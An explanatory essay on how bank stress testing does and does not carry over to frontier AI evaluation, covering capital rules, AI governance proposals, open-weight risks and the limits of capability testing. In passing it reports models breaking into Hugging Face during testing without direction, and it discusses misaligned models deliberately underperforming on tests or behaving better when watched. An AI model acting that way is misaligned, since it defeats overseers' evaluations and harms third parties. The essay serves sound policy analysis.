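# Where the bank stress testing analogy fails for frontier AI evaluation

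## How does a bank stress test work, and who has proposed it as a model for AI?

A bank stress test projects a bank's losses, revenue and capital under a hypothetical severe downturn. US supervisors ran the first large-scale test in 2009, during a financial crisis, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now runs one every year. Since 2023, several writers have proposed these tests, or the supervision built around them, as a model for overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They do not all want to copy the same part of bank supervision, and whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on which part they choose.

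### Capital and the capital ratio

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with money that belongs to its shareholders. The shareholders' part is its capital, and it takes losses first. If a bank with $10bn of capital loses $4bn on bad loans, the shareholders are $4bn poorer and the depositors have lost nothing. Only when the whole $10bn has gone do depositors and other creditors start to lose. (Capital is not cash in a vault, though the word can suggest it. It is the gap between what the bank owns and what it owes.)

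A bank with safer assets needs less capital. Supervisors therefore multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) lists the US weights as zero for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The usual version is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which counts little besides shareholders' equity as capital.

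Suppose a hypothetical bank holds $400bn of Treasury securities, $600bn of mortgages and $700bn of corporate loans. Its assets total $1,700bn, but their weighted total is $0 + $300bn + $700bn = $1,000bn. If the bank has $120bn of capital, its ratio is 12%.

### From scenario to required capital

The US test covers banks with at least $100bn in assets, the largest of them every year and some of the others every second year. The supervisor writes a recession scenario, which is hypothetical rather than a forecast and is the same for every bank. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

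The banks then supply data on what they hold and how risky it is, mostly through reports they already file with regulators. The Federal Reserve runs the data and the scenario through models it has developed or selected itself (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bank may have its own forecast of how it would fare, but that forecast does not decide the result.

The models project losses, revenue and expenses over nine quarters. In 2026, projected loss rates ranged from 1.5% on ordinary mortgages to 17.1% on credit cards. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) attributes the differences between loan types to their sensitivity and past performance, so the projection relies on a long record of borrowers failing to pay. Losses that the bank's revenue does not cover reduce its capital. The supervisor calculates the capital ratio for each quarter and finds the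 lowest.

The last step turns the projection into a rule. A large bank's required CET1 ratio has up to three parts, which the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) sets out: a minimum of 4.5% for everyone, a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5%, and a surcharge of at least 1% for banks so large that their failure would threaten the global system. The test drives the buffer:

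stress capital buffer = the larger of (biggest projected fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5%

with dividends measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A bank whose ratio drops below its total requirement faces automatic limits on dividends and on executives' bonuses, according to HelloBanker's *US Federal Reserve Board announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* (2025).

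Suppose the scenario costs the invented bank $30bn, after counting the revenue it still earns. Its capital drops from $120bn to $90bn and its ratio from 12% to 9%, which is twice the 4.5% minimum, so the bank survives. The fall of 3 percentage points also determines how much capital the bank must hold today. If the bank plans to pay $5bn in dividends over four quarters, or 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.0% + 0.5% = 3.5%. This is above the 2.5% floor, so its total requirement is 4.5% + 3.5% = 8%, or $80bn.

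A bank that held exactly $80bn would lose $30bn in the downturn, pay $5bn in dividends, and end with $45bn, the 4.5% minimum. The invented bank has $120bn, so it has $40bn to spare and can pay dividends freely. If it had lost only $10bn in the scenario, the fall plus dividends would have come to 1.5%. The floor of 2.5% would then have applied, and the requirement would have been 7%.

For simplicity, the example leaves out taxes, holds risk-weighted assets fixed, and treats the loss as a single amount, whereas the real test follows the ratio quarter by quarter. It also ignores changes in the market value of securities, which count towards capital at some of the biggest banks, and assumes the bank is too small for the surcharge. The surcharge can matter more than the test. In June 2026, JPMorgan Chase had the lowest possible stress buffer, 2.5%, but still had a requirement of 11.5% because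 its surcharge was 4.5%. By contrast, DB USA, an American arm of Deutsche Bank, had no surcharge but a stress buffer of 11.5%.

### The results of June 2026

The 2026 test covered 32 banks and projected losses of $708bn. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recovered to 12.7% by the end of the nine quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 stayed above the 4.5% minimum. First Citizens came closest to the minimum, at 6.7%.

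The projected fall was only 1.6 points, despite $708bn of losses, because banks go on earning in a recession. They were projected to take in $719bn after expenses, which left their combined pre-tax income just above zero. The Levy Economics Institute points out that the projected fall had been 2.8 points in 2024. It argues that the fall shrank because high interest rates raised the banks' projected income, while much of the damage that high rates do to the value of their older, fixed-rate assets never reaches the capital ratio. The Federal Reserve's own breakdown of the 2026 result supports the point about income. So even in banking, where the test measures money, the result depends on which dangers the scenario includes.

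The 2026 stress test results changed no bank's capital requirement because the Federal Reserve Board had frozen the buffers in February. The freeze lasts until 2027 so that the Board can revise its models in response to public comments. Board member Michael Barr dissented, saying he wanted buffers that reflected the banks' most recent risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). In September the Board voted 6–1 to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028.

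### How the tests began

In February 2009 US supervisors began assessing the 19 largest American bank holding companies at the same time. These firms held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The supervisors asked how much capital each firm would need to get through two more years of a recession worse than forecasters expected. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put the losses in that scenario at about $600bn, with a loss rate on loans of 9.1%, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s.

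To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with a ratio above 4% for common equity and above 6% for a broader measure of capital. Nine banks already had enough capital, and the other ten were short by a combined $185bn as of the end of 2008, nearly all of it in common equity. Some of the ten had since sold assets or restructured their capital, and earnings in early 2009 were higher than the scenario assumed, so the ten still needed $74.6bn. They had about a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out.

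Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank confidential, but in 2009 they published the results for each bank because they thought openness would do more to restore confidence. They told ten banks to make up a capital shortfall once, and the Federal Reserve said explicitly that it was not setting a new capital standard. Supervisors later began tying each test to a standing capital requirement, as they do today.

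### What the AI proposals borrow

Bank stress testing now combines a test, a set of capital rules and an institution. The test applies the same hypothetical shock to every firm and produces a number. The capital rules attach a consequence to that number. The institution is a supervisor with the data, staff and legal power to run the test and enforce the rules. A proposal can copy any one of these without the others, and the four best-known proposals for AI copy different parts.

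The "technoprudentialism" that the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023 borrows only a mandate and a forum from financial regulation, probably the part furthest from stress testing. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a summary from the consultancy that Bremmer founded, describes an effort to spot and reduce threats to global stability from AI and similar technologies before they do damage, without stifling innovation. The model is macroprudential supervision, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable and not only each bank. The summary likens the proposed mandate to the role of the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, international bodies that watch for financial risks and bring national authorities together. It contains no test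 or capital rule. Those three bodies also don't run the American stress tests or set American banks' capital buffers; a national supervisor with authority over the banks does both.

Nathan Barnard's case study, also from 2023 and written to inform AI regulation, follows the bank test more closely. His main lesson for AI is that evaluations should be kept secret, because developers who know in detail what an evaluation contains can build a model to pass it. The Federal Reserve had kept its stress test models private to guard against the same problem. Barnard also wants an AI regulator as independent as a central bank, though he doubts that the United States would create one. He warns about auditors paid by AI developers, because before 2008 credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, and rated them too generously. He does not propose capital rules for AI.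 The Federal Reserve has since released its models for public comment, so the American test is now more open than the one Barnard described.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, law professor Kathryn Judge also looks mainly at the test. Judge wrote the study for a Microsoft project that asked experts from other fields what AI evaluation could learn from them. It describes how bank stress testing developed more than it proposes a design for AI, and Judge stresses that the benefits of a test vary with the conditions around it. In 2009 supervisors could run a rigorous public test because the Treasury had money ready for any bank that failed to raise its own. Without some way to contain the fallout, Judge argues, supervisors tend to avoid exercises that might reveal bad news. For AI this would mean that whoever runs the test needs to be able to act on a bad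 result.

The most detailed design is also the most recent. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, starts from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and from the American institutions that grew up alongside them. Mehta takes six mechanisms and gives each a counterpart for AI:

| In banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital buffers that grow with risk-weighted assets | "Safety buffers": more testing, audits and controls for riskier systems |
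| Extra requirements for the most systemically important banks | The strictest standards for developers whose failure would harm the whole sector |
| Buffers that rise in credit booms and fall afterwards | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities surge and relax when progress slows |
| Standardised public disclosure | Published figures on computing use, safety evaluations and incidents |
| "Living wills", a bank's plans for its own orderly failure | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
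| Technical expertise inside central banks | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts |

The six do not include the stress test itself. Mehta classes it with the tools that strengthen one institution at a time, and thinks AI already has rough equivalents in the evaluations developers run on single models. Mehta sees nothing in AI that catches risks building up across several developers at once. The proposal therefore borrows the capital rules and the institution, but uses three new metrics instead of the capital ratio to set the size of each buffer. It covers only the systems that AI developers use internally, and would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two US agencies Mehta has in mind can currently compel developers to report.

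These differences matter because an objection to one part may not apply to another. If AI developers have nothing that absorbs losses as capital does, Mehta's buffers need some other justification, but Bremmer and Suleyman's forum is unaffected. If nobody can measure an AI model's abilities reliably, the test and any rule that depends on its result are both in doubt. A supervisor might still be worth having in that case, if only to demand information.

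The closest equivalent to a stress test in AI is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Critics of the bank comparison point to five differences: AI has no balance sheet and no capital to absorb losses, its capabilities are hard to measure, some harms it could cause are irreversible, models change faster than supervisors work, and few firms build them.

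## What in AI could absorb a loss as bank capital does?

When a bank fails a stress test, the shortfall and the remedy are both measured in dollars. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss on any kind of loan. In 2009 ten American banks needed another $74.6bn of capital and had to find it. Today a bank that falls short usually builds up its capital by holding back dividends and share repurchases, as Judge describes.

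A bank can keep its risky loans and hold more capital against them, but a developer whose model fails an evaluation has nothing comparable to hold against a dangerous ability. This is the central objection to bringing bank capital rules into AI. Suppose a test finds that a model can help an amateur break into a power company's network. The developer can retrain the model, restrict who uses it or decide not to release it. Any of these might be sensible, but each changes the model or its use.

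AI companies have balance sheets, but the danger of their models does not appear on them. Mehta, who wants to adapt the bank rules, concedes that AI capability has no "accounting identity to audit". In a bank, the identity is that assets equal debts plus capital. The invented bank in the previous section had assets of $1,700bn and capital of $120bn, so it owed $1,580bn. If $30bn of its loans go bad and nothing else changes, its capital must fall by $30bn, and an auditor who finds any other figure knows that something is wrong. No such equation ties a model's abilities to anything else. A developer can copy a model without using it up, and a new tool can make the model more capable without changing the accounts.

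Mehta lists three more limits. A bank's lenders and trading partners continually reprice its risk, but nobody does this for an AI lab. (A listed AI company has a share price, but harm to outsiders affects it only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay.) AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles last years. AI also has no lender of last resort. Mehta still keeps the template, arguing that AI needs the function of the bank rules but not their form.

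Bank capital pays for losses once they happen. It also discourages risk beforehand, because riskier assets require more of it. The substitutes proposed for AI are much better at discouraging risk than at paying for losses.

### Mehta's safety buffers

The first of Mehta's three metrics, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how widely a misbehaving model could do damage:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, meaning how freely it can use tools, work over long periods and connect to networks. R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the sector.

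A model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.1 has an ECAR of 8. If the developer then connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, its ECAR is 40. The model is the same, but a failure could now spread further, so it makes sense for the score to rise.

Mehta compares ECAR with risk-weighted assets, the denominator of a bank's capital ratio, but ECAR has no equivalent of capital to serve as the numerator. If a bank's risk-weighted assets grow from $100bn to $500bn and its requirement is 8%, the capital it needs rises from $8bn to $40bn, and it can sell shares to raise the other $32bn. If ECAR rises from 8 to 40, there is nothing the developer could raise to cover the increase.

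Scoring A and R against the sector's leaders also has the odd effect that a model's ECAR can fall when the model itself hasn't changed. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, then on a simple proportional scale an A of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and an ECAR of 40 becomes 20. The damage the model could do doesn't halve as a result, though Mehta regards this re-anchoring as appropriate for supervising a whole sector.

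The other two metrics concern testing. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and gives less weight to testers who depend on the developer or have little access to the model:

weighted hours = the sum, over all testing teams, of hours × independence × access

The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure.

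In Mehta's hypothetical example, whose thresholds are only illustrative, about 400 researchers at a lab use an AI agent that can write to a software pipeline feeding other systems. With C at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, autonomy (A) at 0.70 and reach (R) at 0.15, the agent's ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the lab has disclosed only part of what the agent can do with its tools, so Mehta uses the cautious ends of the estimates, 0.85 for A and 0.25 for R, which raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it only because of the uncertainty, which is how Mehta intends to penalize secrecy.

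The strictest tier demands 1,000 weighted hours of testing. The agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but the weights reduce them to 588:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team, with full access to the model's internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside team under contract, able to train the model further | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
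| A national AI safety institute, able only to send the model queries | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The robustness score is 0.62, below a floor of 0.75. The lab must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, suspend its access to the pipeline until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for more independent testing.

The testing hours would not absorb a loss. If the lab buys another 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access, bringing the total to 1,000, the testers may find faults that the lab can then fix, which could prevent a disaster. But if the agent later wrecks a customer's records, those hours restore none of them. Mehta doesn't claim otherwise, and likens the hours to a "haircut", the discount a lender applies to collateral whose value is uncertain. Network isolation comes closer to absorbing a loss, because it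 still limits the damage after the agent has begun to misbehave. But it works more like a cap on how much a bank may lend to one borrower than like capital, because it reduces the possible loss without covering any of what remains.

The value of C is another difficulty. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He credits better algorithms with much of the recent growth in capabilities, and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

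If the agent in Mehta's example used a model of that size, with C at 10²⁶ and the same cautious values for autonomy and reach, its ECAR would be 2.1 × 10²⁵, less than half of what the strictest tier requires. The agent would fall outside that tier even if better algorithms had made it as capable as the original.

The word "effective" is meant to deal with this. Researchers generally use "effective compute" to mean computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the operations, 10²⁶ operations count as 3 × 10²⁶, and the agent is back in the strictest tier. The adjustment works in principle, but somebody has to estimate the conversion rate and revise it whenever methods improve, and Mehta gives no rate. In the worked example, C is simply the figure the lab disclosed.

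Disclosure would also correct the public's wrong estimates if labs reported honestly. Labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, and Mehta's scheme would start as voluntary. Even an exact value for C would only improve the estimate of how much is at risk.

### Money set aside

A cash reserve looks more like capital. A former investment bank trader who now works on making AI explainable has suggested that developers set aside a share of their revenue from tokens, the small units of text for which they bill customers. The share would be 1–3% for narrow models with formally verified outputs, 5–10% for general models that have passed outside tests, and 20–35% or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify. A developer with $10bn of token revenue would have to reserve $2bn to $3.5bn or more in the highest tier, but only $0.5bn to $1bn in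 the middle one. That difference of at least $1bn would give it a reason to make its models easier to verify.

Unlike testing hours, this money could pay people whom a model had harmed. But the size of the reserve doesn't depend on how much harm the model could do. It is calculated from sales, whereas a bank's stress buffer is calculated from a projected loss. A developer in the riskiest tier with $100m of token revenue would hold $20m to $35m, however dangerous its model was. A model that a lab uses only internally, the kind Mehta worries about, brings in no token revenue, so it would add nothing to the reserve.

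One reader objected that banks hold capital because they expose others directly to financial loss, which AI companies mostly don't, and that people who fear misaligned AI are thinking mainly of extinction and lost livelihoods. The former trader agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that money is the part policymakers can control, and perhaps their only means of pressure. The trader also argued that a reserve would work better than the threat of fines, because companies would be unlikely to save for fines in advance. This is a reasonable defence of the reserve as an incentive, but it doesn't show that a few billion dollars would be an answer to the harms the reader had in mind.

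Another candidate is debt that absorbs losses. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have made the most important banks hold enough "total loss-absorbing capacity", which is equity plus long-term debt that the authorities can write down if the bank fails. If they write off $5bn of these bonds, the bondholders lose $5bn and the bank owes $5bn less, which leaves more for its other creditors. An AI company could issue similar bonds, which would help if it owed ruinous damages but not if it caused harm for which nobody could claim damages from it.

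Mendonca and Baily (2026) praise this rule and treat post-crisis bank regulation as a roadmap for AI, but they do not recommend the bonds. They write that none of the post-crisis tools carries over directly, because banks hold financial assets that others can value, while AI systems depend on training data, model weights and computing capacity. In place of capital, they would require the most important AI providers to prove that they have spare systems, that they can switch to them when something fails, and that customers could move to another provider.

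A second AI provider protects customers, such as banks, if the first provider's model stops working. It offers much less protection against a model that works but does harm, and the second provider may share the first's weakness. Mehta points out that a trick for getting round one lab's safeguards may also work on similar systems at other labs.

### Harm that no payment can reverse

Money can remedy many of the harms AI can cause. If an AI agent orders the wrong goods or an outage costs a retailer a day's sales, the developer can pay, and the customer ends up roughly where they would have been. A reserve makes sense for such harms, as does ordinary insurance, but released model weights are a harder case.

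Suppose two equally capable models from different developers pass their evaluations. One developer sells access through its own servers, while the other publishes its model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. A month later, a researcher discovers that both models can write working attacks on software that many hospitals use. The developer selling access can block such requests, retrain the model or switch it off. The developer that published its weights can take down the download page but can't remove the copies already on other people's computers.

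Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, puts it. Correcting the original doesn't help much, because other people can train their copies further to get past the built-in safeguards, a danger that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes. A $3.5bn reserve could pay the hospitals for repairs and lost income, and that would be worth having. It could not prevent the next attack, or the one after that. A bank that lends $1m can lose no more than $1m on the loan, so its supervisor can put a ceiling on the loss. Nobody can put one on the harm from a file that strangers can copy indefinitely. (The cash reserve also fits this case badly because a developer earns no token revenue from copies that other people run.)

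The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw, will be available in a downloadable model within about half a year.

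British legislators have recently treated the two kinds of harm as separate problems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, with "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one and inadequate liability and redress as another. The committee is right to separate them, because even perfect compensation would leave the first gap open. It also observes that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British rule that made developers hold money against harm might therefore not reach those companies.

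### The missing backstop

In banking, private capital is the first protection against losses, and public money or central bank lending is the backstop. In 2009 the Treasury money came to $700bn, far more than the banks turned out to need. According to Judge, this money made a rigorous stress test possible. It helped even before it was spent, because having it available made an honest test safe to run.

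A central bank can flood the financial system with money when private buffers fail, but Mehta acknowledges that no comparable tool exists for use after a misaligned AI system spreads. Mehta concludes that the precautions taken beforehand matter all the more. That is true, but those precautions also have to work without the support that made the 2009 test credible.

The contrast with banks can be overstated. A government could promise public money for the AI harms that money can compensate, as it might after a flood, although Mendonca and Baily say that the American bank bailout encouraged more risk-taking later. An authority that can order a developer to switch off a closed model can also limit the consequences of a bad test result, so it may be more willing to test for problems. This power would do for AI testing some of what the $700bn did for bank testing, but an order to stop would come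 too late once a developer had published a model's weights. The UK lacks this power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among its ten gaps, and notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation.

### Can others absorb the loss?

Defenders of the bank template can argue that someone other than the developer could absorb the loss, which is a better reply than any of the substitutes above. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a payment system, the public's main concern is how soon people can pay for things again, and that depends more on banks and payment firms than on the company that trained the model.

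Financial authorities are already preparing on this basis. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says frontier AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and points to more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models. Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, has told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once. The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 resilience test. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the exercise will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore their services.

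This exercise will test financial institutions, not AI models, despite the headline. It also differs from the test that sets American banks' capital. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes an exploratory, sector-wide exercise in which the most important firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. In earlier rounds, firms modelled the effects of a disruption and, in the 2024 round, attended workshops on how they would respond.

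Money and spare capacity together absorb the shock in these exercises. The scenario in the 2022 round was a disruption to the data behind retail payments. One lesson was that firms should plan to soften the effects, for example by giving customers credit, as well as finding another way to deliver the payment. A customer whose wages don't arrive on Friday can still buy food if the bank lends them the money until Monday. The bank then absorbs part of a loss it did not cause, and it can do this whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI.

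That makes resilience testing useful even if nobody can measure the models well. It also means regulators can't use the test to determine which models are safe to release. The test covers only finance, so hospitals and power companies would need their own exercises. The costs fall on the institutions that have to withstand the attack. Unless liability law shifts some of those costs back to developers, the 2027 test gives them no additional reason to be careful.

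## Can AI capabilities be tested as bank losses are projected?

The Bank of England's exercise can start by assuming that an attack has succeeded. A supervisor deciding whether a model is safe to release has a harder job, because the decision depends on how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Bank supervisors can make estimates of this kind every year because they have records of a great many bad loans.

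### How a supervisor projects a loan loss

For most types of loan, the projected loss is the product of three numbers, according to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025):

loss = exposure × probability of default × share lost

The exposure is what borrowers owe when they default. If a bank has lent $100bn to companies, 6% of that lending defaults in the scenario, and the bank recovers only half of the defaulted amount, it loses $100bn × 6% × 50% = $3bn.

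The exposure comes mostly from the bank's own records. To get the probability of default, Federal Reserve staff fit equations to the past relationship between default risk and conditions such as unemployment and bond spreads, then enter the scenario's figures. The share lost usually comes from what lenders recovered after earlier defaults. In one of its models for the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) set this share at a flat 50% on that basis. Across all 32 banks, projected loan losses came to $625bn, or 6.9% of the loans.

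Banks also lose money to fraud, computer failures and lawsuits, which are rarer and more varied than bad loans. The Federal Reserve sorts these events into seven categories and estimates how often each kind happens and how much each event costs. It relies on a bank's own history for everyday losses and on the whole industry's for the rare, very large ones. This method is probably the closest that bank stress testing comes to projecting an AI accident, but it still needs a record of past accidents.

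### Which terms are missing for AI?

The same calculation for a model that might help an attacker shut down hospitals across a country would have no ledger of exposures to draw on. The exposure would include every hospital running vulnerable software and every patient who depends on those hospitals. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. The share lost would have to cover deaths as well as money.

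Developers judge these risks in words rather than probabilities. In the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating is useful, but readers can't calculate an expected cost from it. A $1tn catastrophe has an expected cost of $10bn if "low" means 1%, but $100m if it means 0.01%.

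Without a loss history from which to estimate the probability of harm, evaluators mostly measure what a model can do. That ability is hard to measure, and it only partly determines the probability of harm. Someone must also use the model for harm, or the model must act harmfully by itself, and the defences must fail.

### Do dangerous abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Jason Wei and colleagues described many apparent cases in 2022. On some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

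In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they scored arithmetic answers by closeness to the right one, the improvement looked gradual.

Steady improvement at each step of a task can sharply raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 32 steps, all of which must work, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 90%, the whole attack works 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 95% it works 19% of the time, and at 99% it works 72% of the time.

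The choice of metric may not explain every sudden jump in performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous metrics.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a supervisor, because an attack that fails near the end may do little harm. The gradual score is still a useful warning if someone chose the right steps to count beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can record partial progress on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would have suggested that no model could.

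### Why a failed test proves little

A model that breaks into a test system has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and testers have no general way to know when they have finished.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues against relying on evaluations, mainly on the grounds that a test can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

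In December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart were also sceptical about forecasting. Developers' safety plans assumed that a weaker "precursor" ability would appear before the dangerous one, leaving time to react. But the gap between them might be shorter than the interval between tests, or both abilities might appear together.

Barnett and Thiergart thought autonomous systems were even harder to assess. To assess misuse, testers only have to find the capabilities that human attackers could find, which is difficult but possible in principle. A misaligned model acting alone might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or might deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart still thought evaluations were useful, including as evidence that a model needs stronger safeguards.

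### What has changed since 2024?

Later experiments have measured the elicitation problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI work far longer on each task than tests usually allow. The models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit new answers repeatedly. Each model attempted every task ten times, half the time with feedback on its answers and half without. With feedback, it learned whether each answer was right or, on the medical test, received a partial score.

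| Test | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
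| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems. The scoring also counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so some of the gain came from extra guesses. That is fair for measuring hacking ability, since an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works, but less fair for medical advice, where the patient may act on the first answer.

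Giving a model more tokens does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, published in January 2026, reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a cybersecurity test, but a much larger token budget barely improved its results. A flat score also does not prove that a model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and say that better tools might raise the flat scores.

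An evaluator can now plot the score against the budget to see whether the score is still rising when the test stops, which Barnett and Thiergart did not discuss. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Such a plot reveals tests that stop too early, but it doesn't supply the missing upper bound, because a new tool can raise a score that had levelled off.

Forecasting has also become more quantitative, but it is still not dependable. AISI tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI later revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,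 then exceeded the revised trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not say whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. They also completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the test could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

The concern about autonomous systems looks stronger than it did in 2024. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing and without human direction. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that a powerful, misaligned model could do harm before its developer released it. A test just before release would come too late to prevent such harm, so some evaluators now want testing to begin during training.

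### What do 300 clean trials show?

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

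A failure rate below 1% can still be too high. A model that receives a million such requests could fail nearly 10,000 times without contradicting the test result. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test. Suppose 10% of real requests use a trick that the testers never tried, and it works half the time. The model then fails on 5% of real requests, despite its perfect score. Banks have a similar problem when a recession differs from past ones, but a model may also behave better because it is being tested, whereas a Federal Reserve examination doesn't change how a mortgage performs.

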